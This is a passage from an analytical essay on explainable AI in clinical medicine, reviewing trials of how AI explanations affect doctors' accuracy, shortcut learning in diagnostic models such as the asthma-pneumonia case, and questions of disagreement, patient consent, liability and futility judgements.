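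change in accuracy = a × G − (1 − a) × L

Here G is 10 percentage points and L is 20, so overall accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. At a hospital where the same AI is right about only half the patients, accuracy falls by 5 points (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5). An explanation that helped doctors judge the advice would raise their accuracy both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, so both hospitals would benefit.

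### Explanations that exposed a biased model

Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 participants saw AI predictions with explanations, which highlighted parts of the patient's X-ray, and 231 saw predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

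*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 points higher with the standard model and its explanations than without AI. That gain includes any benefit from the prediction itself, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the explanation. With biased predictions, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI. Adding explanations reduced that loss by about 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

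The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the biased models' explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour's clinicians had a clue as telling as the corner marker in the invented pneumonia case, but they were still misled. Perhaps they misread it, because a coloured patch over the ribs doesn't specify bone density and also covers the lung behind them. The experiment doesn't show what the clinicians would have done if they had been told in plain words that the model was relying on the patient's bones.

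### Written explanations for lay people and family doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations in words as well as pictures. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's judgements without AI.

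| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly persuade. Written explanations did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the bare prediction when the AI was right in fewer than about 58% of cases.

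A separate image network made the predictions, and GPT-4V wrote a justification for each one, right or wrong. When the network mistook an irregular but benign mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V justified the diagnosis by citing the mole's mismatched halves. Such asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles can have it too, and a lay reader can't tell how much weight to give it. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often cited criteria that the mole met only partly or unclearly.

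In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in their own words. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article, that the physicians did best with the prediction alone and gained least from written explanations. Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient because wrong advice didn't lower their accuracy.

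This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the doctors started at 11.5% accuracy and could lose at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay people started at about 70% and could lose far more. The researchers also caution that the two experiments aren't directly comparable, since the tasks were different.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), written explanations led doctors and medical students to rely too much on an AI when analysing chest X-rays. Each of the 85 participants analysed 80 X-rays, some without explanations and some with one of three kinds.

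### Radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning

The most favorable result for written reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a chain of thought that led to one diagnosis. The chain-of-thought group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the short-answer group. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

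Their figures on how often the radiologists followed the advice do little to support that conclusion. The ranges in the table reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.

| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who read the chain of thought rejected far more wrong diagnoses than those who saw a list, but no more than those who saw a short answer. They also followed a right diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%). If they had been judging the diagnosis by the reasoning, faulty reasoning should have led some of them to reject it. They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves.

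Part of chain of thought's 7.2-point advantage probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out a chain of thought and 75% when it gave a short answer, and that one extra case in 20 could account for up to 5 points. Chain of thought kept an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct, but not when the researchers included only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They note that this restriction removes cases where the advice could have made the most difference. The evidence on wrong advice is also limited, since only four of the 20 chain-of-thought diagnoses were wrong.

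The result for lists is more surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists see a list of five diagnoses as complete and stop looking for others.

### When doctors ignore good advice

The danger discussed so far is too much trust, but a trial reported in October 2026 found that too little trust did more harm. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. An earlier abstract, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), appears to describe the same trial. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced participants, a mix of other physicians and trainees, looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They read every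 scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with only the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

Participants lost more accuracy by overruling the AI's correct advice than by following its wrong advice. Annotations made them less likely to overrule correct advice, and helped most on difficult scans that contained a bleed. When the AI was right and gave annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those without AI. For a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided, that would mean about 88%. This comparison excludes cases in which the AI was wrong. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations, because it compares annotated advice with no advice. The abstract includes no claim that annotations helped readers reject wrong advice.

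The finding that distrust causes more errors than overreliance may partly reflect how often the AI is right. With 50 scans and an AI that is right 80% of the time, a reader has 40 chances to overrule good advice and 10 to follow bad advice. If she overrules 15% of the good advice, she makes 6 errors. If she follows 40% of the bad advice, she makes only 4, even though she is much worse at spotting it. At a hospital with a less accurate AI, overreliance could cause more errors than distrust.

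Doctors' reluctance to use good advice is still a problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to an LLM. Those with access scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Access to a system that could give reasons on request made little difference to the physicians' performance.

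### Expertise, effort and time

Automation bias can cause errors of commission and errors of omission, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls them. A doctor makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system didn't prompt her. Most of the experiments here measure errors of commission.

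Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce even specialists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

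Experience matters partly because it makes advice easier to check. A radiologist can check an annotated spot on a brain scan for blood. A lay person who reads that a mole is asymmetrical can confirm the asymmetry but can't judge whether it suggests cancer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports from earlier studies that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that users defer more as outputs become harder to verify. This could explain why a mark on a scan helped in one trial and fluent text did harm in others. It doesn't explain Jabbour's result, since her participants were clinicians and could see the highlighted areas.

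Checking also takes time. Annotations didn't significantly shorten reading in the brain-scan trial, which Yesil attributes to the work of verifying them. Spitzer's radiologists had no time limit, and the chain-of-thought texts averaged 189 words per case. On a busy shift, a doctor might read only the last line. In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised by the health information network HIFA (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure and automation bias often reduce human review of AI to a cursory approval. Raghupathi argues that a full explanation can do harm in an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, because it delays treatment.

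AI advice has more influence when doctors see it early, so early advice does more good when it is right and more harm when it is wrong. In both of Xu's experiments, participants did worse on cases with wrong advice if they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Whether doctors should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion therefore depends on how often the AI errs and how bad its errors are.

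Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias, since participants know that no real patient will suffer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which patients had used the chatbot beforehand, and did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The result is encouraging, but the notes would also be similar if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't isolate the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong.

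### What clinicians and patients want to know

In interviews about their needs, clinicians often ask for something other than the reasons behind an output. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work. Given a pneumonia score of 0.91, for example, a clinician might want to know whether to start antibiotics now or wait for a blood test. The clinicians largely left it to institutions to establish that a system deserved trust, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with its errors.

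The sample is small and from one country, but the finding is consistent with a survey of radiologists who use a tool that flags brain bleeds. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists*, concludes that fewer false alarms, earlier results and better localisation of the bleed might make the tool more acceptable and useful. All of these improvements would help radiologists do their job without requiring an explanation of the network's computation.

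Clinicians' requests are a good guide to what they will use, but not necessarily to what would make their judgments more accurate. Advice on how to act on an output assumes that the output is right, so clear instructions for a score of 0.91 don't help a doctor notice that the model based the score on a marker in the corner of the X-ray.

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, such as "with a breathing rate of 28, the score would have been 2 instead of 3". These explanations are easy to understand, and software can check them by changing the input and rerunning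 the model. But the finding concerns satisfaction, which is separate from how well people judge an output. In Xu's experiment, lay people given wrong advice did worst with the format that had persuaded them most when the advice was right.

Trust and confidence can mislead in the same way. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists had more confidence in their diagnoses and more trust in the system when it provided explanations. The extra confidence is an improvement only if it is mainly in correct diagnoses. If a vendor reports higher trust, a hospital also needs separate results for correct and incorrect advice.

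### Where explanations have helped and where the evidence is missing

Explanations have helped most clearly when the AI was right, the clinician had doubts, and the explanation pointed to something the clinician could check, as in the brain-scan trial. Even then, explanations can add little to the benefit of a prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain MRI scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, though the last increase wasn't statistically significant. Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found that some clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy less accurately with explanations than without.

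Explanations are most clearly harmful when the AI is wrong and the explanation is fluent or gives a list that seems complete, and the reader can't easily check it. No trial described here convincingly shows that clinicians are better at rejecting wrong advice with an explanation than with the output alone, although the main safety argument for explanations is that they help clinicians do this.

Some studies haven't tested whether explanations persuade clinicians to follow incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, as its researchers acknowledge, so it could detect a benefit from persuasion but not this harm. Other studies include so few errors that their results may depend on a handful of cases. The systematic review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

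The experiments here also don't compare a faithful explanation with an unfaithful but plausible one for the same wrong output. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether better methods for analysing how networks work would make clinicians' decisions safer. Jabbour's result gives some reason for doubt, because the clinicians in her study had a clue to the real fault and mostly failed to use it. A future trial could put the same clue into plain words, give doctors a normal workload, and include enough wrong outputs to measure how many they catch. The trial would also need to test the newer models that hospitals now buy, because Spitzer's and Xu's experiments both used versions of GPT-4.

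## What is lost when a clinical decision rests on an unexplained output

Many objections to unexplained outputs concern what a doctor or patient could do with a faithful explanation, which current products rarely supply, so they don't depend on whether today's explanations improve clinicians' judgement. To sort these objections, suppose the software printed a faithful, readable explanation beside every output and nothing else in the hospital changed. An objection that would then disappear was about the missing explanation, while one that would remain has another cause, perhaps poor data or a choice that nobody offered the patient.

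### Right answers for wrong reasons

A model's test score measures how often its outputs were right, but not why. Sometimes the reason stops holding once a hospital starts to use the model. Someone who can see the reason can step in beforehand, but someone who has only the score won't discover the problem until it affects patients.

The standard example is a large US project from the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one set of records, a network rated a patient who died as higher risk than a survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each patient characteristic. The researchers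 still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

They did so because another program in the project, which learned readable if-then rules, had found that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

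Testing might not catch this error. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthma patients die when treated in intensive care and 25% would die if sent home. A model that predicts 5% matches the hospital's records, and would match another hospital's too if doctors there also send these patients to intensive care. The error would appear only if a hospital relied on the 5% to send someone home.

The philosopher Alex John London rejects the usual lesson of this story. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he argues that the model correctly predicted death under standard care, and that calling it biased assumes it should have predicted something else. Caruana partly agrees. In his slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he describes the original model as correct for an insurer but in need of repair before it guides treatment. London adds that with fuller treatment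 records, even a simple system would learn how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. That is true only if the records include enough asthma patients who didn't receive intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care just to collect such data is usually unethical.

London is right that the model answered the wrong question, but someone still had to notice, and the researchers noticed because they could read a rule. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that makes this kind of reading easier. It gives each characteristic its own curve, f, and adds up the values:

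risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood urea) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score))

A score of −2.2 means a 10% risk. If asthma subtracts 0.5 from the score, the risk falls to 6%. A doctor who knows that asthma raises the risk can change the term to +0.5, which brings the risk to 15%. The real model also has ten terms for pairs of characteristics. Trained on records from the same project, the model again learned that asthma was protective. Its curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original researchers had missed. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and two more complex methods.

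The misleading pattern in the pneumonia records came from how doctors had treated the patients, but such patterns can also come from where X-rays were taken. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) tested pneumonia networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai and Indiana. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. They could also identify with extremely high accuracy which hospital system and department had taken an X-ray, and they adjusted their predictions accordingly.

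Knowing which hospital a film came from can greatly improve a network's ranking of films for pneumonia. Suppose one hospital supplies 1,000 films, 300 of which show pneumonia, and another supplies 1,000, of which 10 do. A network that ignored the lungs and gave every film from the first hospital one score and every film from the second a lower one would rank a pneumonia film above a film without pneumonia about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital, it would do no better than chance.

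The researchers found this fault by testing on outside films and checking whether a network could recognise a film's origin, which didn't require explaining any single output. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a repair that didn't require this either. A network trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from the front or the back did better at an outside hospital. However, someone first had to suspect that the beam's direction was affecting the network's results.

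DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that networks built early in the pandemic to detect COVID-19 relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, they also used generative networks, which can produce altered images for comparison. They warn that outside testing isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. If two hospitals both use a portable machine for their sickest patients, a shortcut based on the machine's marker will work at both.

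Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data instead of in the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "shortcut detectives", networks that test whether a property such as sharpness or contrast is enough to separate COVID-19 X-rays from the rest. These networks found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends quality checks before building a model and notes that more data doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

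The loss mostly affects the people who build, approve and monitor a model. Tests can replace explanations when a shortcut causes errors in the test data, but not when the test hospitals share the practice that created the shortcut, as they probably would with asthma. Someone then has to inspect the model, run a trial or know the data well enough to become suspicious. A doctor with one patient might occasionally notice the fault too, because a faithful note that asthma had lowered the predicted risk would puzzle most doctors. In the thought experiment, the explanation would reveal the fault but not correct it, because the fault is in the data.

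### Whether an average result fits this patient

A test score is an average over many patients, but a doctor has to decide about one. A model could be right for 900 of 1,000 test patients but for only 10 of the 20 who have had a kidney transplant. It would then be right for 890 of the other 980, or 91%, so the overall figure of 90% would not show that the model is wrong for half of the transplant patients.

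Suppose a model puts a transplant patient's risk of deterioration at 20%, and the doctor believes that a transplant roughly doubles the risk. If the estimate doesn't account for the transplant, the doctor should raise it to about 40%. If it does, doubling it would count the transplant twice. Without an explanation, the doctor doesn't know whether to raise the estimate.

Caruana and colleagues also built an interpretable model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 characteristics. It gave one patient a risk of about 93%, and the six terms that contributed most were all drugs, including cancer treatments, steroids and a medicine for nausea. The researchers took this as a sign that the patient's cancer might not be responding well. A doctor who knew that the treatment had worked would know which part of the prediction to doubt.

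Defenders of black boxes reply that medicine has always applied average results without knowing why they hold. Doctors prescribe lithium for mood disorders although nobody fully understands how it works. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) responds to this comparison. Blackman and Veerapen quote one answer, that a doctor at least knows which factors she weighed when she prescribed lithium, and that she can decide against the drug if her patient's age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. They counter that she can equally compare her patient with the people in a black box's training data.

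Their reply works for groups that are missing from the data, and it requires only transparency. A list of inputs can also help. The 46 characteristics in the pneumonia records include asthma, diabetes and kidney failure but not organ transplants, so a doctor would know that the model had no direct information about a transplant. But the reply doesn't solve double counting. A drug trial's average doesn't account for this patient's transplant, so any adjustment is left to the doctor. A personalised prediction already includes some adjustments, and she doesn't know which ones, so she may repeat one. If the model reads the patient's entire notes, the list of inputs won't help, because the notes mention the transplant.

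The vendor could publish a separate accuracy figure for transplant patients, and for common conditions such figures would largely make up for the missing explanation. Rare conditions have too few patients to measure accuracy precisely. If the model is correct for 10 out of 20 patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The doctor therefore loses the most when treating unusual patients, which is also when she most needs to know what the model considered.

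### When the doctor and the machine disagree

Some writers argue that a doctor who disagrees with a machine's output needs the reasons for that output to settle the disagreement. One, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, says a doctor may face a "rationally irresolvable situation" when a black box contradicts her. If she cannot examine the grounds for the output and the system cannot assess hers, the argument goes, she has no rational basis for changing her mind or keeping her view.

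A doctor can still learn from error rates when a model's output is unexplained. Suppose she and the model assess the same 2,000 patients for a blood clot in the lung, and 200 of them have one. The model is right for 90% of the patients with a clot and 90% of those without, and the doctor is right for 85% of each group. If their errors are unrelated within each group, they will disagree on 440 patients.

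| Disagreement | Clot | No clot | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model yes, doctor no | 27 | 153 | 15% |
| Model no, doctor yes | 17 | 243 | 93% |

Overall, the model is right in 270 of the 440 disagreements, or 61%. But it is nearly always right when it rules out a clot that the doctor suspects, and usually wrong when it reports a clot that she has ruled out. Most patients don't have clots, so even a good model raises many false alarms.

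Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that once AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with those of the systems. The table shows why higher overall accuracy doesn't establish such a duty in a particular disagreement. The doctor still shouldn't ignore the alarm, because a 15% chance of a clot in the lung is a good reason to order a scan, which would probably settle the matter without any explanation from the model.

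The table depends on the assumption that the doctor's and the model's errors are unrelated, which error rates alone can't confirm. The doctor misses 30 clots and the model misses 20. Depending on how many of these clots both miss, the model catches between 10 and 30 of the clots that the doctor misses. The model also raises 180 false alarms, and the doctor may make the same mistake in all of these cases or none. When the model flags a clot and the doctor doesn't, the chance of a clot could be anywhere from 5% (10 of 190) to 100% (30 of 30). To narrow this range, a hospital has to collect past disagreements and count how many of those patients had clots, which takes work but doesn't require explanations of the model's outputs.

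A model and the clinicians who use it can make many of the same errors. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a deep network that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without giving a reason. In a randomised trial, the network and the dispatchers missed the same patients, although the network missed fewer. The network was also faster, but the dispatchers did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests with its help. They seem to have disregarded many of its alerts.

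Hildt thinks the lack of explanation may have contributed to the dispatchers' distrust, but she notes that nobody has studied their reasons and that false alarms could also have contributed. In an earlier test on recorded calls, the network's alerts were less likely to be correct than the dispatchers' own judgements. An alert that contradicts a dispatcher is probably even less reliable, so some of the distrust may have been sensible.

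When a doctor and a model disagree, their past disagreements can't show whether this patient is an exception. The doctor may have information that the model lacked, such as a recent long flight, or the model may have responded to a faint shadow that she overlooked. If she could compare her reasons with the basis for the model's output, she could find out. The loss is greatest when no further test could settle the question, or when there is no time for one. If hospital rules require the doctor to follow the model even when she disagrees, her complaint is about authority, and it would remain even if the output were explained.

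### What a patient needs in order to consent

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a man with prostate cancer who can choose between surgery and active surveillance (regular checks without immediate treatment). His doctor recommends surgery and carefully explains the benefits and the risks, including impotence and incontinence. She doesn't tell him that her recommendation came from an AI system's analysis.

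Some argue that a patient can't validly consent to a recommendation based on a black box's output. They reason that patients must understand a recommendation to validly accept it, that they can't understand it without knowing the reasons for it, and that nobody can give them the reasons for a black box's output. Supporters whom Blackman and Veerapen quote add that explaining a diagnosis treats patients with respect and can help them accept bad news.

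Opponents argue that consent has required information about risks and benefits but never an account of mechanisms. Otherwise, they say, nobody could consent to lithium, whose mechanism is not fully understood. Blackman and Veerapen extend this argument to idiopathic conditions, which have no known cause. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. Patients with idiopathic diagnoses routinely consent to treatment, and Blackman and Veerapen found no objections to this in the literature. They therefore suspect that requiring explanations of AI outputs for consent is a double standard.

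The comparison between a black-box diagnosis and a disease of unknown cause is limited, because the cause of a disease is different from the grounds for diagnosing it. Bell's palsy is a sudden weakness of one side of the face, often with no identifiable cause. A doctor may not be able to tell the patient why it happened, but she can say that it came on quickly, that it affects the forehead, and that she found no sign of a stroke. A black box gives a diagnosis without these grounds. That patients can consent without knowing the cause of their illness doesn't show that they can consent without any reason to think they have it.

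Blackman and Veerapen also argue that a doctor doesn't need the model's explanation, whether or not she has other evidence. If she has other evidence, she can use it to explain her recommendation. If she has none, she couldn't assess the model's explanation, so it would be useless to her. The first part of the argument is persuasive and covers most advisory uses, but the second is overstated. A doctor with no other basis for choosing a treatment could still see from the explanation that the model had used an age of 17 for a 71-year-old patient.

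The man with prostate cancer mainly needs the likely outcomes of each option and the model's aim, which a list of the factors behind the recommendation would not give him. Suppose that after ten years, 97 of 100 men like him would be alive with surgery and 95 with surveillance, but that surgery would leave 15 with lasting incontinence and surveillance 3. A model designed to maximise survival would recommend surgery, but a man who cares a great deal about continence might reasonably choose surveillance.

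A patient may also want to know that a model was involved. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule. Clinicians would have to acknowledge AI when it plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, rather than serving as a background tool. The legal basis is *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 US ruling that doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Courts already apply this idea when another surgeon takes over an operation or a trainee takes part. The rule wouldn't require a technical explanation, and it wouldn't give patients a veto over AI or a right to care by humans alone.

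Hospitals can comply with the rule because it doesn't require anyone to explain an inexplicable output. The rule also appears to match what patients want. In *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, Briody, Singh and colleagues report that 96% of respondents at one centre wanted to know if AI interpreted their scans, although people who feel strongly may be more likely to complete a voluntary questionnaire. Deciding when AI becomes a "meaningful participant" will be difficult. For example, software that moves a scan up the radiologist's list offers no diagnosis, but it affects how soon she reads the scan.

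It is uncertain how far US law already requires disclosure of AI use. According to the abstract of *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the duty may extend further when a patient asks, or when the system is more opaque, has an outsized role in the decision, or is meant to cut costs. Joshua Hatherley's *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) questions the view that clinicians must always disclose. In an interview on the AITEC Podcast, he discusses how mandatory disclosure could sometimes do more harm than good. For example, a patient might refuse an accurate test merely because a computer is involved.

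Even with disclosure, patients have no say in whether the hospital uses AI. In *Dr. AI Will See You Now*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Cynthia Chauhan argues that they should take part in that decision. Neither Rodriguez's rule nor a perfect explanation would give them that role. Missing explanations therefore weaken consent less than critics claim, as long as the doctor can give her own reasons. If she has only the model's output, patients who ask why it applies to them are entitled to be told that nobody knows.

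### Justifying the decision afterwards

If a patient is harmed, the doctor may have to defend her decision to the family, her employer or a court. Critics argue that she can't defend a judgement whose basis she couldn't examine, and that holding her responsible for it is unfair. Some predict that doctors will follow the machine to protect themselves. Others, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote in detail, warn that if the doctor says the output seemed reasonable, the patient's lawyer can reply that the injury proves it wasn't.

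A bad outcome doesn't by itself show negligence, which depends on how the doctor acted. For example, two doctors each send a patient home after a model gives a low pneumonia score, and both patients die. The first doctor had examined her patient, found normal oxygen levels and a clear chest X-ray, and checked that the hospital had tested the model on similar people. The second had seen a dense shadow on the X-ray and disregarded it because of the score. Neither knew why the score was low, but only the first has a good defence.

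Defenders of black boxes often compare them with MRI scanners, which most doctors use without understanding the physics. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand it. They prefer to compare black boxes with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, and doctors consult them, weigh them against the patient's circumstances and remain responsible for the decision. But an expert panel, unlike a black box, can say why it recommends a drug, even if its reason is only experience, and a doctor can judge whether that reason applies to her patient.

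Explanations can also increase a doctor's liability. If the screen had shown that a low score depended on a marker in the corner of the film, a doctor who accepted the score would be harder to defend than one who saw only the number. One writer in Blackman and Veerapen's review uses a similar contrast to argue that interpretability must matter to accountability. That seems right, but it means explanations give the doctor more responsibility as well as helping her meet it.

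The hardest case is when a model detects something no doctor can see, such as a future illness in a scan that looks normal. The doctor has no evidence of her own, so she can defend the decision only by citing the model's test results. Much of the responsibility then belongs to the people who built the model and the hospital that approved it. ACR's *Ethics of AI in Radiology* (2019), a joint statement by radiology societies, similarly says that people involved at each stage of a product's life have a duty to understand its risks, warn patients where appropriate and monitor it.

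Missing explanations make it harder to assign blame. Training records and test results can show that a model was defective in general, but not always that the defect caused a particular patient's death. Investigators may be able to rerun the case with changed inputs if the hospital has kept the exact version of the model. If they can't, the patient's family may never learn whether the maker or the doctor was at fault.

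### Judging further treatment futile

Reasons matter most when a decision is irreversible and people disagree about what would count as success, as when doctors judge further treatment futile. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main meanings of futility. Treatment may have too low a chance of benefit, or it may lead to a quality of life that someone considers unacceptable. In intensive care, either judgement can lead doctors to withdraw life support, and the patient then usually dies.

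Suppose a 60-year-old man has been on a ventilator for three weeks. His doctor gives him a 10% chance of leaving hospital alive and thinks that is too low to justify continuing treatment. His wife wants treatment to continue. A model then estimates his chance at 3%. Prince and colleagues warn that a model can turn a two-sided dispute into a three-sided one. The doctor can't settle this dispute by waiting to see who was right, because if treatment is withdrawn, no one will learn whether the man would have survived with it.

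Earlier withdrawals of treatment may also partly explain the 3%. Suppose the training data include 100 similar patients, of whom 10 would have survived with full treatment. Doctors withdrew treatment from 80 of them, including 8 of those 10. The records therefore contain 2 survivors, and the model learns a survival rate of 2%. Withdrawing treatment makes some survivable cases look hopeless, the reverse of the asthma case, in which intensive treatment made dangerous cases look safe. A test on old records would confirm the 2%, and hospitals that relied on this estimate would withdraw treatment more often, producing more records of the same kind. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced.

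A faithful explanation might not expose this fault, because it could list kidney failure, age and time on the ventilator, all plausible signs of a poor outlook. But it could expose a factual mistake. If the explanation listed "bedridden before admission", the wife could reply that her husband had walked to work until the day he fell ill. She couldn't correct that mistake if she were given only the 3% figure.

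Prince and colleagues acknowledge that black boxes pose a special problem in futility disputes, because poor transparency is a major cause of them. Families often don't know what doctors expect, or whether the real reason for stopping treatment is futility or a shortage of resources. Even so, they argue that greater accuracy may sometimes outweigh the lack of reasons, and that doctors' judgements can be opaque too. They insist that doctors or courts must keep final responsibility.

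Their argument is stronger for the prognosis than for the decision. Even if the 3% estimate is accurate, it doesn't show that the chance is too low to justify treatment. Some patients would accept weeks of intensive care for that chance, and others would refuse it even if their chances were much better. The family is entitled to hear why the hospital set its threshold where it did, and a person can explain that even if nobody can explain how the model reached 3%.

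| Complaint | What is missing | Remedy |
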